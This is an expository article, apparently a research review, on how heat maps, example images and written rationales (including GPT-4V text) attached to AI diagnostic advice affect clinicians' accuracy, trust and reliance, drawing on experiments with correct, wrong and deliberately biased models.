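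If doctors behave the same way, rationales will mainly help those who would otherwise have made a mistake, and will do some harm to those who would have been right. A hospital can't withhold them from the second group, because nobody knows at the time whose first answer is right. Khanna and colleagues suggest showing rationales only when the AI is especially confident, which would raise *p* for the cases where people see them. They calculate that this would achieve 70% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 52% when everyone always sees a rationale. The approach works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

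### Different explanations for the same advice

Some experiments show everyone an explanation but vary its type. In a 2024 experiment, 220 physicians in the United States each read eight chest X-rays with AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the advice. The other group saw what the researchers called a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. When the advice was right, 92.8% of diagnoses were correct with the boxes and 85.3% with the comparison images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be chance.

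The physicians spent less time on advice that came with a box, and they were quicker to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. They did not rate this advice as clearly more useful, so they may not have noticed that the type of explanation affected them. Relative to the comparison images, the boxes gained 7.5 points when the advice was right and lost 2.5 when it was wrong. By the formula, boxes are therefore the better choice for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time.

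That result does not show that boxes are better than no explanation, because every physician saw one kind of explanation or the other. The loss is also uncertain, since each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice. Radiologists prepared all the explanations by hand to imitate a good AI system, and a real heat map may be much less tidy.

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) tested whether more explanation is better. In the study, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast images in five rounds of ten images. They worked without the AI in the first round and saw its diagnosis in the second. The third round added a probability for each possible diagnosis, the fourth added the tumour's estimated location, and the fifth marked which parts of that location were more and less certain. The AI was right on 81% of images in testing.

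Adding more explanation did not always improve the clinicians' trust or accuracy. However, they all completed the rounds in the same order, so practice may have improved the results of the later rounds, or fatigue may have worsened them. Rezaeian and colleagues also count a probability as a form of explanation. A clinician can use it to decide how cautious to be, but it does not include a reason for the diagnosis.

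### Individual differences

An explanation can have little effect on average and still change what individuals do. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one junior obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. The participants assessed 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with an AI model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation used heat maps to show which parts of the image resembled parts of images from the model's training data.

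The clinicians' average error in estimating a fetus's age fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate. It fell again to 14.3 days when they also saw explanations, but this further improvement could have been due to chance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians as a group would have done better by copying it. They normally work out a fetus's age from measurements rather than by eye, which makes it more surprising that they did not defer to the model more often.

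Individual responses varied widely. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with the model on every image both before and after. Some clinicians made larger errors with the explanations than without them.

Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. This is more encouraging than the evidence in the previous section, where satisfaction was a poor guide to quality, but it comes from only ten people. Nicolson and colleagues found that age, experience and opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, although in such a small group they could have detected only a very strong predictor.

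The clinicians became slightly more confident in their estimates when they had explanations, but they did not trust the model more. Average agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, a change that could be due to chance. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some clinicians lost trust because the model's comparisons did not match the way they judged the images themselves. By the end of the study, the clinicians were also less comfortable with the idea of using such a model at work, and their average rating had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5.

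Professionals can want an explanation even when it makes little difference to them. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied a tool that helps decide whether cancer patients with COVID-19 need a hospital bed. Of their 23 participants, who included doctors, nurses and pharmacists, 20 wanted to know which factors contributed to a recommendation. The participants assessed five invented patients with only the tool's score, then five more with the score, a SHAP bar chart and a plot of earlier patients' results. Their trust in the tool, satisfaction with it and understanding of it did not change significantly.

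In each set of five patients, the tool wrongly recommended sending one home, because it considers only the severity of COVID-19 and these patients needed a bed because of their cancer treatment. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias but made some participants rely on the tool too much through confirmation bias. Each condition had one wrong recommendation, each for a different patient, so the effect of the explanation is hard to separate from the difficulty of the case.

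### Who relies more on AI advice

Doctors who generally trust technology tend to rely more on AI advice, and experienced doctors tend to rely on it less. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found both effects, though small, among 223 dermatologists in Germany with an average of 15 years' experience. Each dermatologist classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw AI advice, and could then change the answer.

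These dermatologists rarely changed their minds, and under-reliance on the advice was a much bigger problem than over-reliance. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%) and lost a correct answer in the other 82. The result was a net gain of 57 correct answers, about 1% of all 5,352 decisions, which matches the average improvement that Küper and colleagues report.

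In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and accepted the AI's recommendation in 79% of the cases where it differed from their own first diagnosis. Professors accepted it in 66% of these cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. The more experienced professors rejected the recommendation more often, but their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they did so, about the same rate as the senior residents' 14 of 30. Most rejections were mistakes because the AI was very accurate.

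Experience with the task also affects who benefits from an explanation. AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which 106 radiologists and 117 internal medicine and emergency physicians read chest X-rays with advice that only sometimes included a visual annotation. According to Nicolson and colleagues' summary, the explanations could help the non-specialists, but the radiologists did not improve significantly. A radiologist has probably already seen most of what an annotation could point out.

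Attitudes to AI are a less reliable predictor. In the first of Vinas and colleagues' experiments, physicians who viewed AI more positively, or who thought the labels more reliable, did not follow the wrong labels significantly more than others did. This fits poorly with the results for dermatologists. One possible reason is that the physicians had only the label to rely on, so even a sceptic might have followed it, whereas a dermatologist looking at a lesion can rely on her own opinion.

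### Why the results conflict

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, covered 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or with displays of uncertainty. Of those 53, 38 reported benefits, such as better understanding or more accurate diagnoses, and 22 reported that some explanations increased mental effort or caused over-reliance. These figures add up to 60, so at least seven studies must have reported both.

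The evidence on trust is no clearer. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one of the seven, 70% of pathologists agreed, when asked directly, that the explanations had increased their trust, but the ultrasound study, which measured trust before and after, found no increase. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on clinicians' self-reports.

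Higher trust does not prove that decisions have improved. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy, but the doctors and nurses trusted an AI that listed contributing factors less than they trusted the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat (an average of 4.62 versus 4.95). A review could therefore count this study as a success or a failure, depending on whether it looked at accuracy or trust.

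Few of the studies are strong enough to be conclusive. In the review of medical imaging by Ud Din and colleagues, a study could count as having a low risk of bias only if it included at least 20 clinicians. The median study had ten, so fewer than half of the 51 can have met that standard. The reviewers tentatively conclude that explanations based on examples or medical concepts improve decisions more consistently than heat maps and other feature attributions, which mostly improve clinicians' opinions of the system. By contrast, boxes worked better than comparison images in the experiment with 220 physicians, but those boxes were hand-drawn and precise, and many of the heat maps in the review were probably not.

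Studies also differ in how often the advice is wrong. Researchers who want to study over-reliance have to include enough wrong advice to measure it, often more than a working system would give. About a quarter of the advice was wrong in the experiment with medical students, and half of the predictions were wrong in Bergomi and colleagues' study of COVID-19 patients. The formula shows how much this matters. With the students' gain of 6.3 points and loss of 4.9, the same rationales would have these effects:

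| Share of advice that is right | Net effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | +5.2 points |
| 73% | +3.3 points |
| 50% | +0.7 points |
| 30% | −1.5 points |

Three research teams could therefore test the same explanation on equally skilled doctors, and one could report a clear benefit, another no detectable effect and the third clear harm. Their results would agree if each team separately published the gain when the advice was right and the loss when it was wrong. A hospital could then combine those two figures with its own system's accuracy on its own patients, which may be well below the accuracy in the published experiment.

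## Experiments with explanations that point to the wrong factors

Even a system with a good record sometimes explains its advice with a factor that makes no sense to the professional reading it. The model may rely on a misleading shortcut, the explanation method may misrepresent how the model reached its advice, or the model may have picked up a real pattern that the professional doesn't know about. To see how people react, researchers have shown them false explanations of good advice and accurate explanations of bad models.

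### What an unexpected factor can mean

In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that accompanies a diagnosis in its training data but has little to do with the disease, such as the letter "R" on the COVID-19 X-rays. Developers can easily miss a shortcut because it may work just as well on test images from the same hospitals. *Mask of Truth* notes that researchers therefore overestimate their models, which then do poorly on data from other sources.

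Models can also use patients' characteristics as shortcuts. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes models that detect fluid in the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The accuracy of most of these models differed between men and women and between white and Black patients. The models could also predict a patient's race, gender and age from the image. A heat map is badly suited to exposing such a shortcut, because no single spot on an X-ray indicates a patient's race.

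The explanation method can also be at fault. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that some methods are unstable and may give different explanations for the same data and model. If a strange factor disappears when a developer runs the method again, that factor probably came from the method. Even an accurate heat map can be easy to misread. Abgrall and colleagues note that such a map indicates where a model is "looking" but not what it "sees". A bright patch over the heart looks like a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia, but the model may have responded to a shadow in the lung behind the heart.

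Sometimes the factor is a real sign that the expert has overlooked or never learned about. Abgrall and colleagues point out that a factor can improve predictions considerably without a clear causal link to the outcome. The priest's visit that predicted death in intensive care is one such factor.

A pattern can be real and still be dangerous to act on. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* discusses a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals had sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A doctor who trusted the prediction and sent such a patient home would withhold the treatment that had lowered the risk.

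| Source of the odd factor | Sensible response to the advice | How a researcher could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a shortcut | Doubt the advice, especially for patients unlike those in the training data | Cover the suspicious part of the image and rerun the model, or test it at another hospital |
| The method misreports the model | Disregard the explanation and treat the advice as if it had none | Rerun the method, or randomise the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes |
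| The pattern is real but unfamiliar | Give the advice weight, unless acting on it would break the pattern | Look for the same pattern in new patients and find out what causes it |

A doctor looking at one patient's results on a screen cannot run these tests, so she has to guess whether the model or the heat map is at fault. If she guesses wrong, she may reject good advice because the heat map is faulty, or accept a biased model's advice because she blames the heat map.

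### Heat maps that exposed biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether hospital clinicians would notice a shortcut if a heat map showed it. Their experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, involved 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, the participants came from 13 US states and took part online between April 2022 and January 2023.

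Each clinician read nine case descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was responsible. The first two cases had no AI advice, the next six did, and one had the opinion of an imaginary colleague. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see either the AI's scores alone (231 people) or the scores with heat maps (226 people).

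Of the six cases with AI advice, three came from a standard model and three from a biased one. Syfrah, a website with a copy of the trial's registration, describes three biased models. One always gave a high score for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, another did so for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and the third did so for COPD if the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. Each clinician encountered only one of these biases, which did not affect the scores for the other two diagnoses. Clinicians in the heat-map group saw a Grad-CAM map over the X-ray if a score was above 50 out of 100.

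Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered the biased models' heat maps obviously wrong, because they highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness. The heat maps for the model that linked old age to pneumonia highlighted low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The team expected clinicians to notice the problem and stop relying on the scores.

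Without AI advice, the clinicians' judgements were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| | Scores only | Scores and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models reduced accuracy from 73% to about 62%, and the heat maps raised it only to about 64%. That increase was not statistically significant. Healthcare Dive reports it as 2.3 points, slightly more than the difference between the rounded figures in the table. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. One would expect this from models whose bias could only raise a score.

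Many clinicians may have missed the bias partly because they weren't looking for it. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% did not know an AI model could be systematically biased. Jabbour also stressed that a clinician has to understand what the explanation means. To work out the pneumonia model's flaw, a clinician would have to see that the highlighted area was bone, realise that weak bones are a sign of age, and conclude that the model was responding to age instead of infection. A clinician who noticed the strange location could also have blamed the heat map instead of the model, and so had a reason to keep following the score. The published figures do not show how many clinicians reasoned in any of these ways.

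The experiment took place online rather than on a ward, and the participants were younger than average for their professions. None were radiologists, who might have understood the heat maps better. Jabbour and colleagues suggested that clinicians may need training with explanations and written descriptions might work better than images.

### Four combinations of advice and explanation

Kayser and colleagues compared written rationales with heat maps. The 85 participants had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. They ranged from medical students to doctors training in radiology, and most were in the United Kingdom or Romania. All had completed a short screening quiz. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

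Participants saw four sets of 20 images. One set had no explanations, one had heat maps, one had written rationales, and one had both. Participants thought each set used a different AI, but the same network supplied all the advice and was right on 70% of the images. Those who scored in the top fifth received double pay as an incentive to concentrate.

Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the midpoint of three radiologists' ratings for factual correctness, so "more correct" and "less correct" in this table are relative to the other explanations in the study:

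| | More correct explanation | Less correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | *Convincing*: the AI correctly reports pneumonia and explains it well | *Confusing*: the AI correctly reports aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) but explains it badly |
| **Wrong advice** | *Misleading*: the AI wrongly reports bleeding into the air sacs but gives a good explanation | *Revealing*: the AI wrongly reports a partly collapsed lung and gives a poor explanation |

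In the convincing example, participants were very accurate, especially with the written rationale. Across all the convincing cases, they were also more likely to say "definitely" instead of "maybe" than in the other three types of case. In the confusing example, participants were less accurate with explanations than with the advice alone, because a bad reason led some of them to reject a right answer. In such cases, accuracy was 6.6 percentage points higher with written rationales alone than with heat maps alone, and 5.7 points higher than with both.

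This advantage probably arose because participants were generally inclined to agree with text, which made them less accurate when the advice was wrong. In the misleading cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI if it gave a written rationale than if it gave no explanation. Across all cases with wrong advice, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 points lower than with heat maps and 7.3 points lower than with both.

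In one example, a poor explanation helped participants notice that the AI was wrong, and they did better than with the advice alone. Heat maps seem to have been particularly helpful. When participants correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, they rated less correct heat maps as more useful. They did not do so for text, perhaps because a fluent sentence looks much the same whether it describes the right finding or the wrong one.

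Kayser and colleagues also grouped the cases by whether the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice (convincing and revealing) or did not (confusing and misleading). In the mismatched cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. Heat maps and text together lowered it by 3.9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. In the matched cases, the two together raised accuracy, by 6.3 points according to one passage of the paper and 4.3 according to another. This gain remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some of the other differences did not.

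Over all 80 images, these gains and losses cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly among the four formats.

### The formats that participants preferred

At the end of the study, participants ranked the four supposed AI systems:

| Format | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Heat map and written rationale | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
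| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

The written rationale had the best average rank and scored highest on all five characteristics in the questionnaire. Participants also rated it the most useful format case by case, although it led them to accept the most wrong advice. Heat maps came last, even though participants caught more errors with them than with text.

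Participants' preferences were somewhat related to usefulness. The combination of heat map and text was a close second in preference, and it was the most useful format when the explanation matched the advice. Participants also tended to rate explanations as more useful in cases they got right. But they couldn't check their answers against the radiologists' during the study, and a doctor who couldn't check hers at work would have little chance of discovering that her favourite format was making her less careful.

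The combination also took the most time, averaging 43.1 seconds per image, compared with 36.0 seconds for advice alone. Participants spent about as long on cases with poor explanations as on cases with good ones.

### Birds, buildings and faces

Researchers have deliberately used wrong explanations in other medical tasks too, by shuffling the reasons given for insulin doses and by showing medical students misleading text. Several larger or more tightly controlled experiments were done outside medicine. Most of their participants were not professionals, so the results are better evidence of how people in general respond than of how specialists would.

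In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify the bird species in 12 photographs. They counted 83 as experts based on a bird identification test, not their jobs. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and an explanation, and then answered again. The AI was right about six photographs and wrong about six, and in each group three explanations were correct and three were incorrect.

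An explanation was either a sentence about the bird's features or three photographs of supposedly similar birds. Morrison and colleagues counted it as wrong if it did not fit the species the AI named. In one case, the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler but showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart as the most similar birds. Wrong explanations reduced accuracy, particularly among the non-experts, according to Baer and colleagues' summary of the study. An experienced birdwatcher can recognise the warbler without help, so she needs the photographs less.

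Using logic puzzles, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) observed that misleading explanations influenced people's decisions even though the AI's advice was right. They call this the "XAI halo effect".

Wrong explanations could also do harm after the AI has gone, if people learn from them. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 members of the public, who sorted buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. After a first test, one group worked alone, one saw the AI's answers, one saw answers with correct explanations, and one saw answers with wrong explanations. The AI's answers were always right. The wrong explanations mentioned features that really were visible in the picture but did not belong to the style that the AI had named, so looking at the building would not expose the mistake. Everyone then took a final test without help:

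| Help during the main task | Final test | Change from the first test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| AI answer | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| AI answer and correct explanation | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| AI answer and wrong explanation | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations impair people's ability to do the task alone, but their results support this only weakly. The nine-point gap between the correct and wrong explanation groups in the final test was not statistically significant. Much of that gap existed before the AI gave any help, because the group that later saw correct explanations had done better on the first test. The groups' improvement differed by only 2.5 points. There is stronger evidence of harm from the main task, where people with wrong explanations performed worse, and from participants' own descriptions of the three styles,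 which showed flawed reasoning.

Faulty heat maps had little effect in an experiment on guessing ages. For *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) recruited 1,058 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most groups saw a model's prediction, and some also saw one of three heat maps. The "strong" map, from the model that made the prediction, highlighted eyes, wrinkles and mouths. The "spurious" map came from a different model, which they had trained on photographs whose background brightness indicated the person's age. The "random" map highlighted arbitrary patches near the edge of the picture.

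| Information shown | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and strong map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |

The errors rose as the maps got worse, but the differences among the last four rows were small enough to be due to chance. Almost all of the benefit came from the prediction. Because the prediction was the same in every row, the spurious and random maps misrepresented a reasonably good model, and ignoring them did workers no harm. In Jabbour's experiment, however, the heat maps pointed to a real flaw, and clinicians who ignored them kept following a biased score.

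### Explanations that are only partly wrong

Real explanations are usually only partly right. For example, a heat map might cover most of a tumour and some healthy tissue beside it. Baer and colleagues therefore tested explanations with four degrees of faithfulness on 200 people from Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. All had at least a bachelor's degree, but the task needed no professional knowledge.

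Baer and colleagues showed participants jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A peak or valley somewhere on each curve determined its class, but the curve also had random ups and downs of similar size. For some participants, a heat map highlighted exactly the right stretch of the curve. For others, the researchers had moved the highlighting sideways so that it overlapped the right stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. The maps otherwise looked alike. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

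| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70% overlap, most of the benefit was gone, and dropping to 55% made no meaningful difference. The experiment could not establish whether 85% was worse than 100%. With perfect heat maps, some participants worked out the rule and scored highly while others scored close to chance, a split that the averages don't show. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%.

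If the same held for medical explanations, improving a method's faithfulness from 55% to 70% might not help doctors at all. The exact threshold would probably be different, though, because Baer and colleagues chose meaningless curves so that participants could not use prior knowledge. A radiologist who sees a heat map slightly to one side of a tumour can look at the tumour itself.

Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the heat maps were perfect. With the flawed maps, people who felt they understood the AI predicted it no better than those who did not.

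### Trust

Bad explanations do not reliably make people trust an AI less. Chu and colleagues asked participants to rate how understandable and reasonable the heat maps were on a scale from 1 to 7. The strong maps averaged 5.37, and the random maps, which mostly missed the face, averaged 4.71. One participant noticed that the AI had done "a poor job recognizing face or features" but accepted its predictions because the ages sounded right. This was sensible because the AI's predictions in this experiment were good.

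Baer and colleagues note that earlier studies had conflicting results. In some, explanations increased trust even when they were wrong, while in others, nonsensical explanations reduced it. Spitzer and colleagues cite one experiment on identifying offensive tweets and another on law and criminal justice, which found that incorrect explanations can affect people's trust.

The format of an explanation can influence trust regardless of its content. Kayser and colleagues' participants thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written rationales, although both gave equally accurate advice. If a hospital replaced heat maps with text, trust in the AI might rise even though the system had not improved.

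### Following the advice

Chu and colleagues also measure what they call trust, the distance between a person's guess and the model's prediction. Researchers in this field usually distinguish trust from reliance, and this measure is closer to reliance. Faulty heat maps did not significantly increase the distance, even when the prediction was poor. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect, because the random maps could have moved guesses up to 1.5 years further from the prediction.

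In other experiments, bad explanations did discourage people from following the AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had been winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. Many people have opinions about pop songs, so they may have been more willing to disagree with the AI than a clinician looking at an ambiguous X-ray.

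Morrison and colleagues measure reliance with two rates. One is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to right advice, and the other is how often people who start with a right answer keep it despite wrong advice. The dermatologists in the previous section would score 10% and 86%. For each rate, the effect of false explanations is

$$D = R_{\text{correct}} - R_{\text{incorrect}},$$

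where the two terms are the rates with correct and incorrect explanations. Suppose, as an invented example, that people switch to right advice 60% of the time when the explanation is correct and 40% when it is incorrect. *D* is then 20 points, which means that false explanations cause under-reliance. If *D* is negative for the other rate, false explanations make people more likely to hold on to a right answer, and correct explanations are the more deceptive ones.

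Among medical participants, the format of an explanation mattered as well as its quality. In Kayser and colleagues' study, participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a written rationale and 63.8% on average in the other formats. Clinicians in Jabbour's study kept following biased scores even when they came with heat maps that her team had considered obviously wrong. Neither result suggests that professionals will automatically reject advice because its explanation is bad.

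### Accuracy, and when a bad explanation helps

A bad explanation of correct advice gives people a reason to reject the advice, as in Kayser and colleagues' confusing cases and the experiment with birds. *Can You Explain That?* (2019) found the same effect in a game in which online workers asked a program questions to identify a secret picture. Incorrect explanations made players lose more often, apparently because they stopped believing correct answers. Correct explanations did no better than no explanations.

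But in games where most of the program's answers were wrong, players did much better with explanations than without, because the explanations helped them recognise doubtful answers and ask further questions. One of Morrison and colleagues' bird pictures shows how this can happen. The AI misidentified a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs in its explanation were of Tennessee warblers. By the study's definition, the explanation was incorrect because it did not fit the AI's answer, but a careful participant could have used it to identify the bird correctly.

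For bad explanations to improve accuracy overall, they have to accompany bad advice often enough. Kayser and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. A heat map and text together gained 4.3 to 6.3 points when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, and lost 3.9 when it did not. The gains and losses balance when the share of matching cases is

$$\frac{3.9}{6.3 + 3.9} \approx 38\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{3.9}{4.3 + 3.9} \approx 48\%,$$

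depending on which figure for the gain is right. For heat maps alone, the published comparisons imply a gain of at most about 1.8 points and a loss of 4.9, so the two would have to match in at least 73% of cases. Wrong advice did tend to come with less correct explanations in this study, which is encouraging. But Kayser and colleagues selected the images to include a wide range of explanation quality, so the study does not show how often the two would match in a hospital.

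People also have to recognise when an explanation is bad. Kayser and colleagues' participants had training in reading chest X-rays, and poor heat maps helped them catch errors. Jabbour's heat maps should have been just as revealing, but clinicians who saw them were barely more accurate than those who did not. The two experiments differed in many other ways, including how the AI went wrong, so training may not explain the different results.

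In all of these experiments, the researchers designed the strange factor to be an error in the model or the explanation. None tested a factor that looked wrong to the participants but was a real sign of disease. Training clinicians to reject every odd explanation would have raised their scores in Jabbour's experiment, but at work it could lead them to dismiss advice that was right for a reason they had not learned.

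## Experiments with rationales written by language models

In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more wrong advice when it came with a written rationale than with a heat map. Text may be more persuasive because it leaves less for the reader to do. Someone looking at a heat map over a photograph of a mole must decide what is there and whether it suggests cancer, whereas a sentence such as "The irregular border suggests melanoma" names a feature and links it to a diagnosis, as a colleague would.

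Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, describe two ways a language model's rationale could mislead people. A fluent rationale is easy to follow, so readers may think they understand a diagnosis better than they do. It can also change what they see. Someone who has just read about an irregular border may look again at an unclear outline and decide it is irregular. Doctors should be harder to mislead, since they know more about what a melanoma looks like. Xu and colleagues ran two large online experiments, one with the public and one with physicians.

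### Skin photographs and the public

Both experiments used the same four formats. One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The other groups saw the diagnosis with a Grad-CAM heat map, with three similar pictures that had the same diagnosis, or with a written rationale in bullet points. The rationales came from GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images.

In the first experiment, 623 members of the public each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Its advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change for each format in percentage points:

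| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written rationales helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with showing only the diagnosis and confidence, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. Neither difference alone was statistically significant, but the rationales significantly widened the gap between people's accuracy with right and wrong advice. They improve overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, by the formula *L* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from rationales when the AI is right and *L* is the loss when it is wrong. The AI here was right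 83% of the time, so the net gain was 2.9 points.

Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right, even poorly rated text raised accuracy by about 9 points more than poorly rated similar pictures and about 11 points more than poorly rated heat maps. People who were checking the reasons should have gained less from bad ones. The text rarely described features that did not exist, but it often applied vague criteria to features that were only partly visible. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the rationale cited the mole's mismatched halves. Harmless moles can also be lopsided, but a reader without medical training might not know that.

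### Physicians and medical students

The second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. Their task was much harder. For each of 12 photographs, they typed in up to three possible diagnoses, and the photographs covered 34 skin conditions. The AI was right about roughly 9.5 of the 12. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained:

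| Shown with the diagnosis | First diagnosis right | One of three diagnoses right |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar pictures | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written rationale | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Written rationales helped least on both measures, but the 8.1-point gap between the first and last rows of the middle column could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. The preprint gives a p-value of 0.268 in the text and 0.205 in a table, both far above the usual 0.05 threshold.

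*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department. Some press coverage overstates how certain the result is. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, written for MIT News, reports that clinicians performed best with only the model's prediction and does not mention the uncertainty. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the published figures as 17.7% and 25.8%, the same as in the preprint, and notes that the difference is not statistically significant. The ranking also depends on the measure, because heat maps did slightly better than the prediction alone when any of three diagnoses counted.

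The prediction may have been so helpful without a rationale because recognising a diagnosis is easier than recalling it. A physician who cannot think of "pityriasis rosea" may see that it fits the rash when she reads it, and she then needs less explanation.

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise, but their unaided accuracy was too low to fall much. They received about 380 wrong suggestions in total, and if they were as accurate on those cases as on the others, they would have known the right diagnosis without help only about 44 times. Measuring accuracy also fails to detect some over-reliance, because a physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis followed bad advice without becoming less accurate.

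Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students to find out whether experience made the difference. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was also right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, after adjustment for other characteristics. But the definition is loose, because a student who rejected wrong advice and then made a different mistake would also count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. People with less skill are less likely to solve the cases that the AI gets wrong, whether or not they defer to it.

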